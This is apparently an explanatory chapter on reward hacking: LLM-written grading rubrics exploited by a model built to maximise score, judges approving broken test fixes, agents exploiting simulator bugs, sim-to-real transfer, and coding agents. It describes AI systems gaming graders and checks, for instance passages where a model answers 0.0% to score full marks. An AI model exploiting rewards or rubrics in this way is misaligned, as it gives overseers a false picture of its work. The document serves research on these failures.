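Language models often write the rubrics too. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer. One question asked for a single definite probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The evidence included no prevention trials, so an honest answer had to explain that the evidence gave no basis for a number. But a rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that there were no trials. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100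 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

For each question, one model wrote a rubric, and Claude Opus 5 read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded that answer and an honest one. Claude Opus 5 then checked its own answer against a prepared certificate, which listed the claims that the evidence did and did not support. Qin and colleagues counted a rubric as exploited if an answer that violated the certificate scored at least as high as the honest one. The table shows results for five of the eleven models that wrote rubrics.

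| Source of the rubric | Exploited, 150 questions | Exploited, 45 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| Rubrics faithful to the certificate | – | 0% |

The hard questions were those for which at least two of three reference models had already produced exploitable rubrics, so the first column is a better guide to how common the problem is. The last row shows that sound rubrics were possible for the hard questions, but those rubrics drew on certificates explaining why each question had no answer. A team training a model on thousands of new questions would seldom have such certificates.

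Asking for better rubrics helped only somewhat. When Qin and colleagues added an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence, exploitation on the hard questions fell from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5, from 42 to 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5. The first two drops could be due to chance. Qin and colleagues did not check whether the new rubrics also rewarded refusals to answer questions that had an answer.

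All these rates depend on the model that does the final check. When Qin and colleagues changed only the checker and kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and grades, the share counted as exploited was 33 percent with Claude Opus 5, 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. They also did not train a policy. Their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training normally has to find exploits through its rewards, which may take longer or lead to different exploits.

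When a model judges computer code, running the code can show whether the judge was right. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had one language model write new tests to block known wrong solutions to programming tasks, and another judge whether each test would work. Of the 61 favourable verdicts that Rajan could check by running the tests, 30 were wrong. Even in the runs that first discarded any test the correct solution failed, 16 of 42 (38 percent) were wrong. The judge declared seven exploitable tasks repaired, but only one was. Rajan recommends relying on execution wherever it can settle the question, but developers use rubrics mostly for tasks that can't be checked that way.

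## How do agents exploit the simulator itself?

Running a program or simulating a robot avoids the mistakes of a human or machine judge, but a simulator can be wrong too. Developers usually check it on the motions they expect, such as walking, falling and gentle collisions. An optimiser also tries motions that nobody thought to check, and keeps whichever scores best. Training moves towards strange motions that a fault makes look fast and discards those that a fault makes look slow, so only the first kind of fault continues to have an effect.

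Suppose a simulator makes five of 10,000 possible gaits look far too fast and another five far too slow. A tester who checks 100 gaits at random has a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. A search that tries all 10,000 and keeps the fastest will always pick one of the five that look too fast. A shorter search may miss those five, so a simulator that seemed sound can fail when someone trains for longer or with a better algorithm.

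Even decades of use may not reveal a bug in a simulator. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that played the Atari game Q\*bert and found a way to finish the first level without moving on to the second. The platforms blinked and it kept gaining points, which raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

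### Faults in simulated physics

Karl Sims, whose walking creatures had scored well by falling over, also tried to evolve swimmers. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps with the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant within each step. For a body part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

1 + (ωh)²,

where h is the length of a step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once every six seconds gains about 1 percent in energy per second, which nobody would notice. If it swings three times a second, its energy grows about 33-fold in a second. Sims's creatures twitched small body parts quickly and shot through the water on this free energy. Others jumped by knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision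 code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

In 1997 Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm, and the problem turned out to be in the simulator. The controllers were applying forces too large for the simulator to store, so the values rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which earned a perfect score.

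Rejecting any force above a set limit would close this loophole. Checking the physics would also have exposed it, because an aircraft can't stop without a force acting on it. Lehman and colleagues report that the episode led to ideas about using evolution to find software bugs on purpose, and that this work later helped establish the field of search-based software engineering.

### Hide-and-seek

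*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the hide-and-seek experiment with the endless playing field. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and neither team scored.

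This head start let the hiders run away behind a wall when the field had no edge. The physics was correct, but the designers had left out a boundary. They added a 10-point penalty for going too far outside a square 18 metres wide, as much as ten steps of successful hiding could earn. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, but Packt Hub, a technology site that summarised OpenAI's post on the work, says it happened in rare cases.

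When Baker and colleagues reduced the variety of the training environments, the agents went through fewer stages of strategy and counter-strategy. There were six stages in the full game, four without walls but with one to three agents per team and varied boxes, and two with only one agent per team. In that last setting, the hiders again ran away using boxes as movable shields.

In the full game, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes after about 25 million episodes. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders then learned to move the ramps to the edge of the field and lock them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But about 270 million episodes later, the seekers learned to carry a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" on it to the fort.

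In the simulator, an agent moved by applying a force to itself, whether or not it was touching the ground. So an agent on top of a box could propel itself through the air and bring the box along by holding on to it. A person standing on a real box can't move it this way, because their feet push it back as they pull it forward, and the forces cancel.

A designer could have patched this by allowing the force only when the agent stood on the ground. Instead, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their fort, a defence that Baker and colleagues count as the sixth stage. It only partly worked. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

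The hiders also learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner of the field at the right angle, so that they went through the wall. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to how the physics engine, MuJoCo, handles contact. Many simulators let objects overlap slightly between time steps and then push them apart, so a hard push at an awkward angle can leave an object on the wrong side. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalised both teams for taking objects outside the field, which would remove the benefit of this trick but doesn't correct the contact physics. According to Packt Hub, seekers also found that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a ramp against a wall at the right angle.

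Errors in simulated contact can also give agents energy that they would not have in reality. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots evolved by Cheney and colleagues in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, to save computing time. Evolution produced robots with very few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The force the simulator applied to push them out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, changed how the simulator chose its time step and added damping on contact with the ground.

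### A gap between two programs

The StarCraft agents ran away so that the game's built-in player fought for them. They exploited a fault in how the game interacted with the software that connected it to the agents, rather than in the physics.

The score was not at fault either, since it measured whether the team won, and the built-in player did win battles. But it did not prevent the exploit, because it did not measure who had done the fighting. Winning without the built-in player's help would have required each agent to control its unit precisely and coordinate with the others, while running out of the area took one simple movement. After the researchers repaired the boundary, the benchmark became popular for research on teams of agents.

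### Doom inside a neural network

The simulator can also be a world model, a neural network trained to imitate an environment. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player earns a point for every time step survived, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the task.

In "World Models" (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then evolved a small controller that played only inside these predictions during training.

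In some games during early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. A player's movements have neither effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the controller could reach situations unlike any in the random recordings, and that the predictions were wrong in those situations. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state, which they compare to seeing the game engine's memory and not just the screen.

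To make such exploits harder, the researchers made the predictions less certain. The network assigns probabilities to several possible next states, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the odds. In its usual form, it raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a monster has a 10 percent chance of firing at τ = 1. The chance rises to 16 percent at τ = 1.3, but falls to 1.2 percent at τ = 0.5 and to about 3 in 10 billion at τ = 0.1.

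Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game. The ± values show how much scores varied.

| Temperature τ | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

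At the two lowest temperatures, controllers scored close to the maximum inside the model but slightly worse than random play in the real game. At τ = 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so almost any policy would have scored nearly perfectly, and the controller had no chance to learn to dodge. This failure differs slightly from the disappearing fireballs because the controller did not have to find an exploit.

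At a temperature of τ = 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored 1,092 in the real game, well above the previous best of 820. A higher temperature made the model too difficult to learn much from. At τ = 1.30, the controller's scores in the model and the real game nearly matched, but its real score was lower than at 1.15, so close agreement between a simulator and reality does not by itself identify the best training setting. Scores in the model were highest where real scores were lowest, so choosing the temperature required tests in the real game.

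The experiment doesn't show that this particular kind of randomness is necessary. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, asked whether adding ordinary noise to a predictable network would do as well. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that a choice between distinct outcomes suits events such as a monster firing or holding still, but the experiments in the table vary only the temperature.

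### Robots trained in imagined video

World models have since become far more realistic, and researchers now use them to train robots. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model built on a video generator with about 5 billion parameters. The model generates video of what would happen if the robot carried out its planned actions. The policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and another network judges from the generated video whether the task succeeded.

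Reinforcement learning can still reward the policy for exploiting the model's errors instead of doing the task. Jiang and colleagues describe a case where the model generates a successful grasp, but the same actions fail when the robot carries them out. They give two reasons why such errors build up. The model generates each stretch of video from its own earlier output, so small mistakes grow. Training also changes the policy, so the robot starts to act in ways that were rare in the model's training data.

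If the model gets each stretch of video right 99 percent of the time, it gets an entire sequence of 10 stretches right 90 percent of the time, and one of 50 only 61 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore start some imagined episodes shortly before a critical moment, often one where the current policy has failed. They also keep the first camera image as a fixed reference to stop the scene from drifting. Partway through training, they record the improved policy in the actual environment and retrain the world model on the new data.

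They tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that stood in for the real world. Every method that trained further could use 2,500 recorded LIBERO attempts for each of four task groups. The table gives success rates for policies that started from a single demonstration per task.

| Further training | Average of all four groups | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 13.8% |
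| Reinforcement learning in LIBERO itself | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| Reinforcement learning in an earlier world model, WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| *WoVR* | 69.5% | 35.8% |

Training in even the earlier world model improved the policy more than the same number of attempts in LIBERO, so a simulator with errors can still be useful. But it brought no improvement on long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its lower reliability. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from exploitation, because a model too inaccurate to learn from would also bring no improvement. *WoVR* also uses a larger video generator than WMPO, with about 5 billion parameters rather than 1.3 billion.

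Other work from 2026 treats the problem as unsolved. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) says that world models need continuous improvements in accuracy as policies train in them. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each imagined episode is, and gives unreliable episodes less weight. This improved results on LIBERO, but the estimates rely on hand-picked warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, so a policy could still exploit errors that trigger none of them. *WoVR+* (October 2026) concluded that existing methods either do not address reliability explicitly or address only one part of it at a time.

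### Do simulator bugs matter?

One view is that these exploits are a nuisance but sometimes useful. A policy that surfs on boxes would not work on a real robot, so it mainly wastes the researcher's time. Lehman and colleagues point out that exploits also reveal software faults that would otherwise have remained, and in many of their cases, fixing the fault was enough to get the intended behaviour.

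Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem underlying simulator bugs is "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designer's description of the task rested on a false assumption. The same failure can occur in the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. In their example, the designers of a system that optimises road traffic might assume that the traffic-routing software has no security holes, or never think about the question, and a capable agent might find one. More complicated tasks involve more assumptions of this kind.

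The two views fit different exploits. Free energy from the Euler method exists only in the simulator, so a policy that depends on it fails outside. The StarCraft agents exploited a real interaction between two programs, and their trick would have worked wherever people used the same software. An attack on a traffic system would also work outside the simulator, and language-model agents have found similar gaps in the environments where they write code. Exploits can also arise without a simulator, as when an electronic circuit on a laboratory bench evolved into a radio receiver.

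Every task description leaves something out, as Krakovna and colleagues say, but an omission matters only if the agent can reach it and score better by using it. In a small environment, designers may be able to close the important gaps one by one, but it is hard to know when they have finished. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that first put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Baker and colleagues first thought that hide-and-seek probably had no strategies beyond the fourth stage, but they then found two more stages and now think the sixth is probably the last.

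Repairing faults one at a time works least well for world models. In a hand-written simulator, a programmer can fix the line of code that lets an agent push itself through the air. A world model has no such line, so developers usually collect more data where its predictions failed and retrain the model. The agent's policy then changes too, and may move into new situations where the model has little data.

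## Do policies trained in simulation work on real robots?

Policies trained in simulation can work on real robots, but a high simulated score is weak evidence that a particular policy will. By 2019 researchers had used simulators to train policies that controlled real drones, remote-controlled cars and four-legged walking robots. Other policies solved their task in simulation but failed almost every trial on the robot. Such failures are caused by differences between the simulator and the world, which roboticists call the reality gap.

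Part of the gap between simulated and real performance comes from errors in the simulated physics. A simulator may get the friction of a floor wrong, ignore the delay before a motor responds, or treat a soft ball as hard. Unrealistic sensing also contributes. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) gave simulated agents their exact position, but the real robot's estimates from its wheels and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres, twice the distance that counted as reaching the goal. The team had to fit a laser scanner, which cut the error to about 7 centimetres.

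Errors in a simulator can make a controller that an engineer wrote by hand look either better or worse than it is. They tend to make a trained policy look better than it is, because training tends to keep the policies that benefit from the errors.

### Why the best simulated policy is overrated

Suppose a designer compares 100 gaits whose real speeds have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The simulator's estimate of each speed has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, equally likely to be too high or too low. The errors roughly cancel over all 100 gaits, but the gait that ranks first in simulation probably has a large error in its favour. The table shows how far the top gait is ahead of the average one, assuming the real speeds and errors are normally distributed.

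| | One simulator | Average over 16 simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in simulation | 0.56 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Real lead | 0.11 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

When each gait is scored in only one simulator, four-fifths of the winning gait's lead is simulator error. Averaging each gait's score over 16 simulators with independent errors gives a winner with a lower score that is actually faster.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the simulation optimisation bias. Let J(θ) be the return that policy θ earns on average over all the versions of the physics that the designer considers possible, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average return over n versions drawn at random. The bias is

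E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ),

where each maximum is over all policies and E is the average over possible draws. The bias can't be negative. The policy that is really best has an average simulated score of exactly J, and in every draw the winner scores at least as high as that policy. Adding more versions never increases the bias on average.

This argument assumes that the real robot behaves like one of the simulator versions the designer could have sampled. If all 16 simulators leave out the same thing, they share an error that averaging does not remove.

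### Agents that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues found a shared error of this kind in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. When an agent hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as many game engines do to make control smoother for human players. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from the agent's start to its end point, even if that line went through a wall. Agents trained for 500 million steps learned to use slides as shortcuts, but on the real robot, bump sensors stop the wheels on contact.

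To find out how much this distorted comparisons between agents, Kadian and colleagues scanned a laboratory room in three dimensions and built a copy of it in Habitat. They tested nine trained models on 15 routes, three times each, in both the room and the copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours. They then calculated the correlation between the models' simulated and real scores, which they call the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

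| | Original simulator | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Kadian and colleagues tested the simulator with sliding on and off at 11 levels of random error in the agent's movements, and kept the combination with the highest correlation. The best level of error was zero, as in the original simulator, so the only change was to switch off sliding. The team took the result for movement error as a sign that its model of those errors did not match the robot. They chose the settings using the same nine models, so the new correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the highest of 22 results is likely to be partly due to chance. Switching off sliding is easy to justify without the correlation, since the real robot can't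 slide.

Besides cheating, a likely cause of the low correlation of 0.18 is that eight of the nine models succeeded almost every time in the original simulator, which left little variation to correlate with the real results.

On success weighted by path length, the three models trained with sliding dropped from an average of 0.77 in the original simulator to 0.61 in the real room, while the other six dropped only from 0.63 to 0.55. Sliding therefore seems to have inflated simulated scores, but the models trained with it still did slightly better in reality than the rest. Those three models had also trained without movement errors, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of sliding. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on a robot. That may be true of particular routes, but it is a stronger claim than these averages suggest.

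A high correlation also doesn't mean that a policy will do as well on the robot as in the simulator. If every policy succeeded twice as often in the simulator as on the robot, the correlation would still be 1.

### Noise and minimal simulations

Researchers in artificial evolution worked on the gap long before this. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They measured how its sensors and wheels responded, fitted equations to the measurements and added random noise. A controller that depends on one exact sensor reading can do well in a noiseless simulator, but noise makes it unreliable, so evolution is less likely to keep it.

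Researchers evolved controllers in simulation for a Khepera robot to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp, using no noise, the level measured on the real robot, or twice that level. The match between simulated and real behaviour depended on the noise level and was very good when the noise was realistic. The researchers judged the match subjectively over 30 evolutionary runs and acknowledged that the Khepera is probably much easier to simulate than many other robots.

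Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulator can be very inaccurate as long as controllers can't rely on the inaccurate parts. He proposed modelling only the few interactions that a task needs and randomly varying everything else from one trial to the next. For example, a designer may know that a sensor pointed in some direction returns a value between 0 and 13, but not how the values are spread. If the simulator always returned 7, a controller could come to depend on that value. Changing the pattern of values from trial to trial prevents this, because the controller can then depend only on the range, which is correct.

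Controllers evolved in this way carried out a simple memory task on a real Khepera. Others steered a larger robot towards a triangle rather than a square, under very noisy conditions. Jakobi claims success only for controllers that score well on every trial, a stricter requirement than a high average. For example, if a simulator flaw is present in one trial out of ten, a controller that exploits it might gain 20 points in that trial and lose 1 point in each of the others. It would still gain 1.1 points per trial on average, so selecting for average score alone would keep it.

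Jakobi considers identifying what to vary the hardest part, because a simulator's accidental features can be subtle. Randomly switching sliding on and off in Habitat would have made the shortcuts unreliable, but a designer who had not noticed the sliding would have had no reason to do that.

### Predicting transfer and fitting the simulator

Another approach is to test some policies on the robot during the search. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), Koos and colleagues based their 2010 work on the hypothesis that the fittest solutions in simulation often depend on things the simulator models badly. The review credits them with coining the term "reality gap", although Jakobi and colleagues had used it in a title 15 years earlier. The transferability approach, developed by Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, scores each controller on its performance in simulation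 and on how well it is likely to transfer. The transfer score is estimated from the controller's characteristics, based on tests of a few controllers on the robot.

Suppose gait A has a simulated speed of 1.5 metres per second and a predicted error of 1.2, gait B has a speed of 1.0 and an error of 0.2, and gait C has a speed of 0.8 and an error of 0.3. Gait C is slower than B and has a larger predicted error, so the search drops C and keeps A and B. The designer can then choose B. Adding the two scores would require deciding in advance how much speed a unit of predicted error is worth. But the predicted error is also a proxy, and it may be wrong for controllers unlike any the researchers have tested.

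Designers can also use real tests to correct the simulator, as Jakobi and colleagues did with their measurements of the Khepera. More recent methods run a policy on the robot, compare the result with the simulator's prediction, adjust the simulator and train again. But more than one set of simulator settings may fit the data. If a simulated robot has twice the real mass and twice the real motor force, it accelerates exactly like the real one on an open floor. The error shows up only when the robot pushes something, and a policy trained to push boxes in this simulator would need more force than the real motors can produce.

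### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation applies Jakobi's idea to the simulator's physics. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new random values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor delay. The policy has to work across many sets of values, so it can't depend on any one of them. Varying mazes and platform levels to help agents learn the right goal is a similar method, but it changes the layout of the world rather than its physics.

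Muratore and colleagues tested policies trained in simulation on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each ball policy had 40 trials across eight starting points, and each cart policy had 10 trials. Policies trained with a single set of physical values, supplied by the manufacturer, solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained with randomised physics transferred in most cases. All the policies had trained with noisy sensor readings, so sensor noise alone was not enough for transfer here.

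Their method also estimates when a policy has been trained on enough variety. It trains a candidate policy on one set of random simulators, then retrains copies of it on other sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate on the simulators they were trained on, the candidate has adapted too closely to the first set. The process repeats with more simulators until an upper estimate of the difference falls below a limit the designer has chosen. This requires no trials on the robot, but it uses a lot of simulation. With ten copies, each trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only an eleventh of the simulated experience goes into training the policy the robot will use. The estimate covers only the kinds of variation that the designer included.

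Too much randomisation also causes problems. If friction can take any value from almost none to several times that of rubber, no single gait may work well across the whole range, and the policy may learn a forceful or overcautious one. The best range therefore depends on what the policy can already do, which depends on the reward.

### Penalties for effort and jerky movement

Many simulated exploits use movements that a real motor can't make or that would damage it. Karl Sims's swimmers, for example, got free energy by twitching small body parts. Designers often discourage such movements with reward terms such as

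reward = task reward − w × (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)²,

where aₜ is the current motor command, aₜ₋₁ is the previous one and w sets the strength of the penalty. A similar term can penalise large torques, which are the turning forces at the joints.

Suppose a reward subtracts w times the squared change in a robot's command at each step. In a faulty simulator, twitching earns 1.2 points per step before this penalty, with a squared change of 4. Walking earns 1 point with a squared change of 0.5, and standing still earns nothing and has no penalty. The robot scores highest by twitching if w is below about 0.06, by walking if w is between about 0.06 and 2, and by standing still if w is above 2. A wide range of weights favors walking in this example, but a real reward may have several such penalties, and their combined effect can be hard to predict.

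These terms also reflect a guess about where the simulator is wrong. They steer training towards gentle movements, which simulators usually model more accurately, much as a penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps a language model near answers that its reward model can score reliably. They would not have prevented the sliding in Habitat, because sliding required no unusual effort.

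### Choosing the reward and the randomisation together

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to choose both the reward and the randomisation for a small four-legged robot. It built on Eureka, which keeps whichever GPT-4-written reward leads to the best simulated performance. Rewards chosen this way tend to leave out terms that limit torque or jerky movement, so *DrEureka* also instructed GPT-4 to consider safety, stability and smoothness.

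Ma and colleagues then tested the policy trained with the resulting reward in the simulator, changing one physical quantity at a time and recording the range over which the policy still worked. Given these ranges, GPT-4 produced 16 proposals for which quantities to randomise and by how much. For bounciness, it used only the lower half of the range because the task did not involve bouncing. Ma and colleagues trained policies on every proposal and tested them all on the robot.

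The robot was supposed to walk at 2 metres per second along a five-metre track. The table shows average results on the real robot.

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Chosen by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka without safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With safety instruction | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| With safety instruction | Chosen by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
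| With safety instruction | Full ranges from the test | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| With safety instruction | GPT-4, without ranges from the test | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| With safety instruction | GPT-4, with ranges from the test | 1.66 | 4.64 |

The reward made the largest difference. When it was written without the safety instruction, the policy did not walk at all on the real robot, while the reward written with the instruction produced a policy that walked even without randomisation. Good randomisation then increased walking speed by 0.45 metres per second, but bad randomisation was far worse than none. When GPT-4 had to choose the randomisation without the ranges from the test, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers counted them as failures, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection.

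The test of ranges changes only one quantity at a time, so it can miss failures that occur only when several change together. A robot may cope with a slippery floor or a heavy load, but not with both at once.

The comparison with human designers is less informative. The human-written setup trained a policy for a whole range of speeds, and Ma and colleagues say that the ranking of the two approaches matters less than whether theirs works. In a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The best of the 16 policies turned it 9.39 radians, against 3.24 for the human design, but on average the policies turned it 4.67 radians and dropped it after about 16 seconds. The best policy was chosen by its results on the robot, so its score is probably too high, as with the best simulated gait.

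### Where transfer stands

Ma and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, although their simulator could not accurately model a soft, bouncy ball. In the laboratory, the robot, strapped to a central support in case it fell, stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds. Outdoors, with a limit on its speed, it stayed on for more than four minutes over grass, pavements and wooden bridges, even when someone kicked the ball.

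These two results can't describe the same conditions. If the robot had the same constant risk of falling outdoors as in the laboratory, it would last four minutes about twice in ten million attempts. The outdoor setting or the speed limit must have made the task easier, or many of the laboratory trials must have ended for reasons other than ordinary falls. The main account doesn't give the number of outdoor attempts, so the four-minute run shows that such a policy can transfer, but not how often it does.

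Demonstrations often don't report how many attempts failed. A policy that works 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of producing at least one successful video in ten attempts. Even when every trial is reported, there can be too few to establish reliability. If a robot succeeds in ten trials out of ten, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 40 successes out of 40, the lower limit is 93 percent.

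In robot manipulation, how well simulated results predict real performance depends largely on how closely the simulator matches the real setup. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared policies that had learned from real demonstrations. Their performance on real robots had a correlation of −0.475 with results on a general simulated benchmark, so policies that did better on the benchmark tended to do worse on the robots. With simulations of the actual tasks, the correlation rose to 0.895.

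*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results for picking up objects and results from 752 real tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. *X2Real* (2026), which evaluated a policy trained only on real data, found a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general manipulation tasks, and 0.74 across all its tasks. The policy put a spoon into a bowl every time on the real robot and 80 percent of the time in simulation, but it did so in different ways in the two settings.

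These results show that a carefully matched simulator can be a good test of a finished policy, but they are much weaker evidence that policies trained in the simulator will work on real robots. A policy trained on real data could not have learned the simulator's errors, whereas training in the simulator would reward a policy for exploiting them. Similarly, average speed was a sensible measure of human driving until a policy learned to raise it by blocking the ramp. To test transfer, researchers would have to train policies in the simulator, keep training after the simulated scores level off, and measure real performance throughout. The results for picking up objects also may not hold for walking robots or cars, which depend on different parts of the physics.

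### Training on real hardware

Training on the robot itself would close the reality gap, but it is slow. Jakobi cites an experiment in which evolving a Khepera robot to drive without collisions took 65 hours for 100 generations. Training on real hardware also doesn't stop the learning algorithm from exploiting its score, as an experiment with electronic circuits showed.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. A computer connected ten transistors in different ways through a board of programmable switches and measured the output of each physical circuit. The target was 25,000 cycles per second. Engineers normally set the timing of such a circuit with a capacitor, but Layzell provided none.

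Rewarding only oscillation did not work, because random circuits almost never oscillate. Layzell therefore added a shaping reward for any strong output, even if it was noise. Above 60 cycles per second, the fitness was

a + k × (f_min ÷ f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The ratio rewards a steady frequency. Below 60 cycles per second, only the strength counted, so that a circuit could not earn points for frequency by picking up the 50-cycle hum of the British electricity supply.

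Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits with high fitness had a weak output with a rapidly changing frequency. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough in that time to score well. Layzell had blocked the electrical hum but not these radio signals.

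The circuits ran on real hardware, so there was no simulator to exploit, and they did output the measured signals. The score was at fault because it did not require a circuit to generate its own signal, and the test was too short to show that the frequency was unstable. A longer test in a shielded room would probably have ruled out the radios. Moving to hardware removed simulator errors but gave the search more to exploit. Dharna and colleagues point out that a simulation would not have allowed this exploit, because a programmer would hardly have thought to include radio waves from other computers.

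Even the successful oscillators depended on details of the laboratory. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In a typical oscillator, replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30 percent. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them.

A circuit evolved on physical hardware also fails to transfer if it works only on one board in one room. Evolving it on several boards with different transistors, and sometimes switching off nearby equipment, would apply domain randomisation to real hardware. A circuit that depended on one board or on that equipment would then no longer work consistently, but each additional board and setting would slow an already slow process.

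## Do language-model agents carry reward hacking out of training?

Language-model agents carry reward hacking out of training, at least into tasks similar to those they trained on. Whether it also leads to other kinds of harmful behaviour is less settled, because some experiments found a strong effect and others a weak or inconsistent one. Coding agents raise a similar question to simulated robots, because they train mostly on artificial tasks where a program can check the result, and customers then use them on software that no training task contained.

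### How a coding environment gives its reward

A coding environment gives the agent a repository, which is a project's folder of code with a record of its earlier versions, and an issue, which is a written description of something that needs fixing. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code until it decides it has finished. The environment then runs hidden tests and gives a reward if they pass.

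Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating* that developers usually build these environments from public projects. They find a fixed bug, restore the repository to the version just before the fix, and choose tests that fail on that version and pass on the repaired one. This makes it easy to produce thousands of tasks without human judges.

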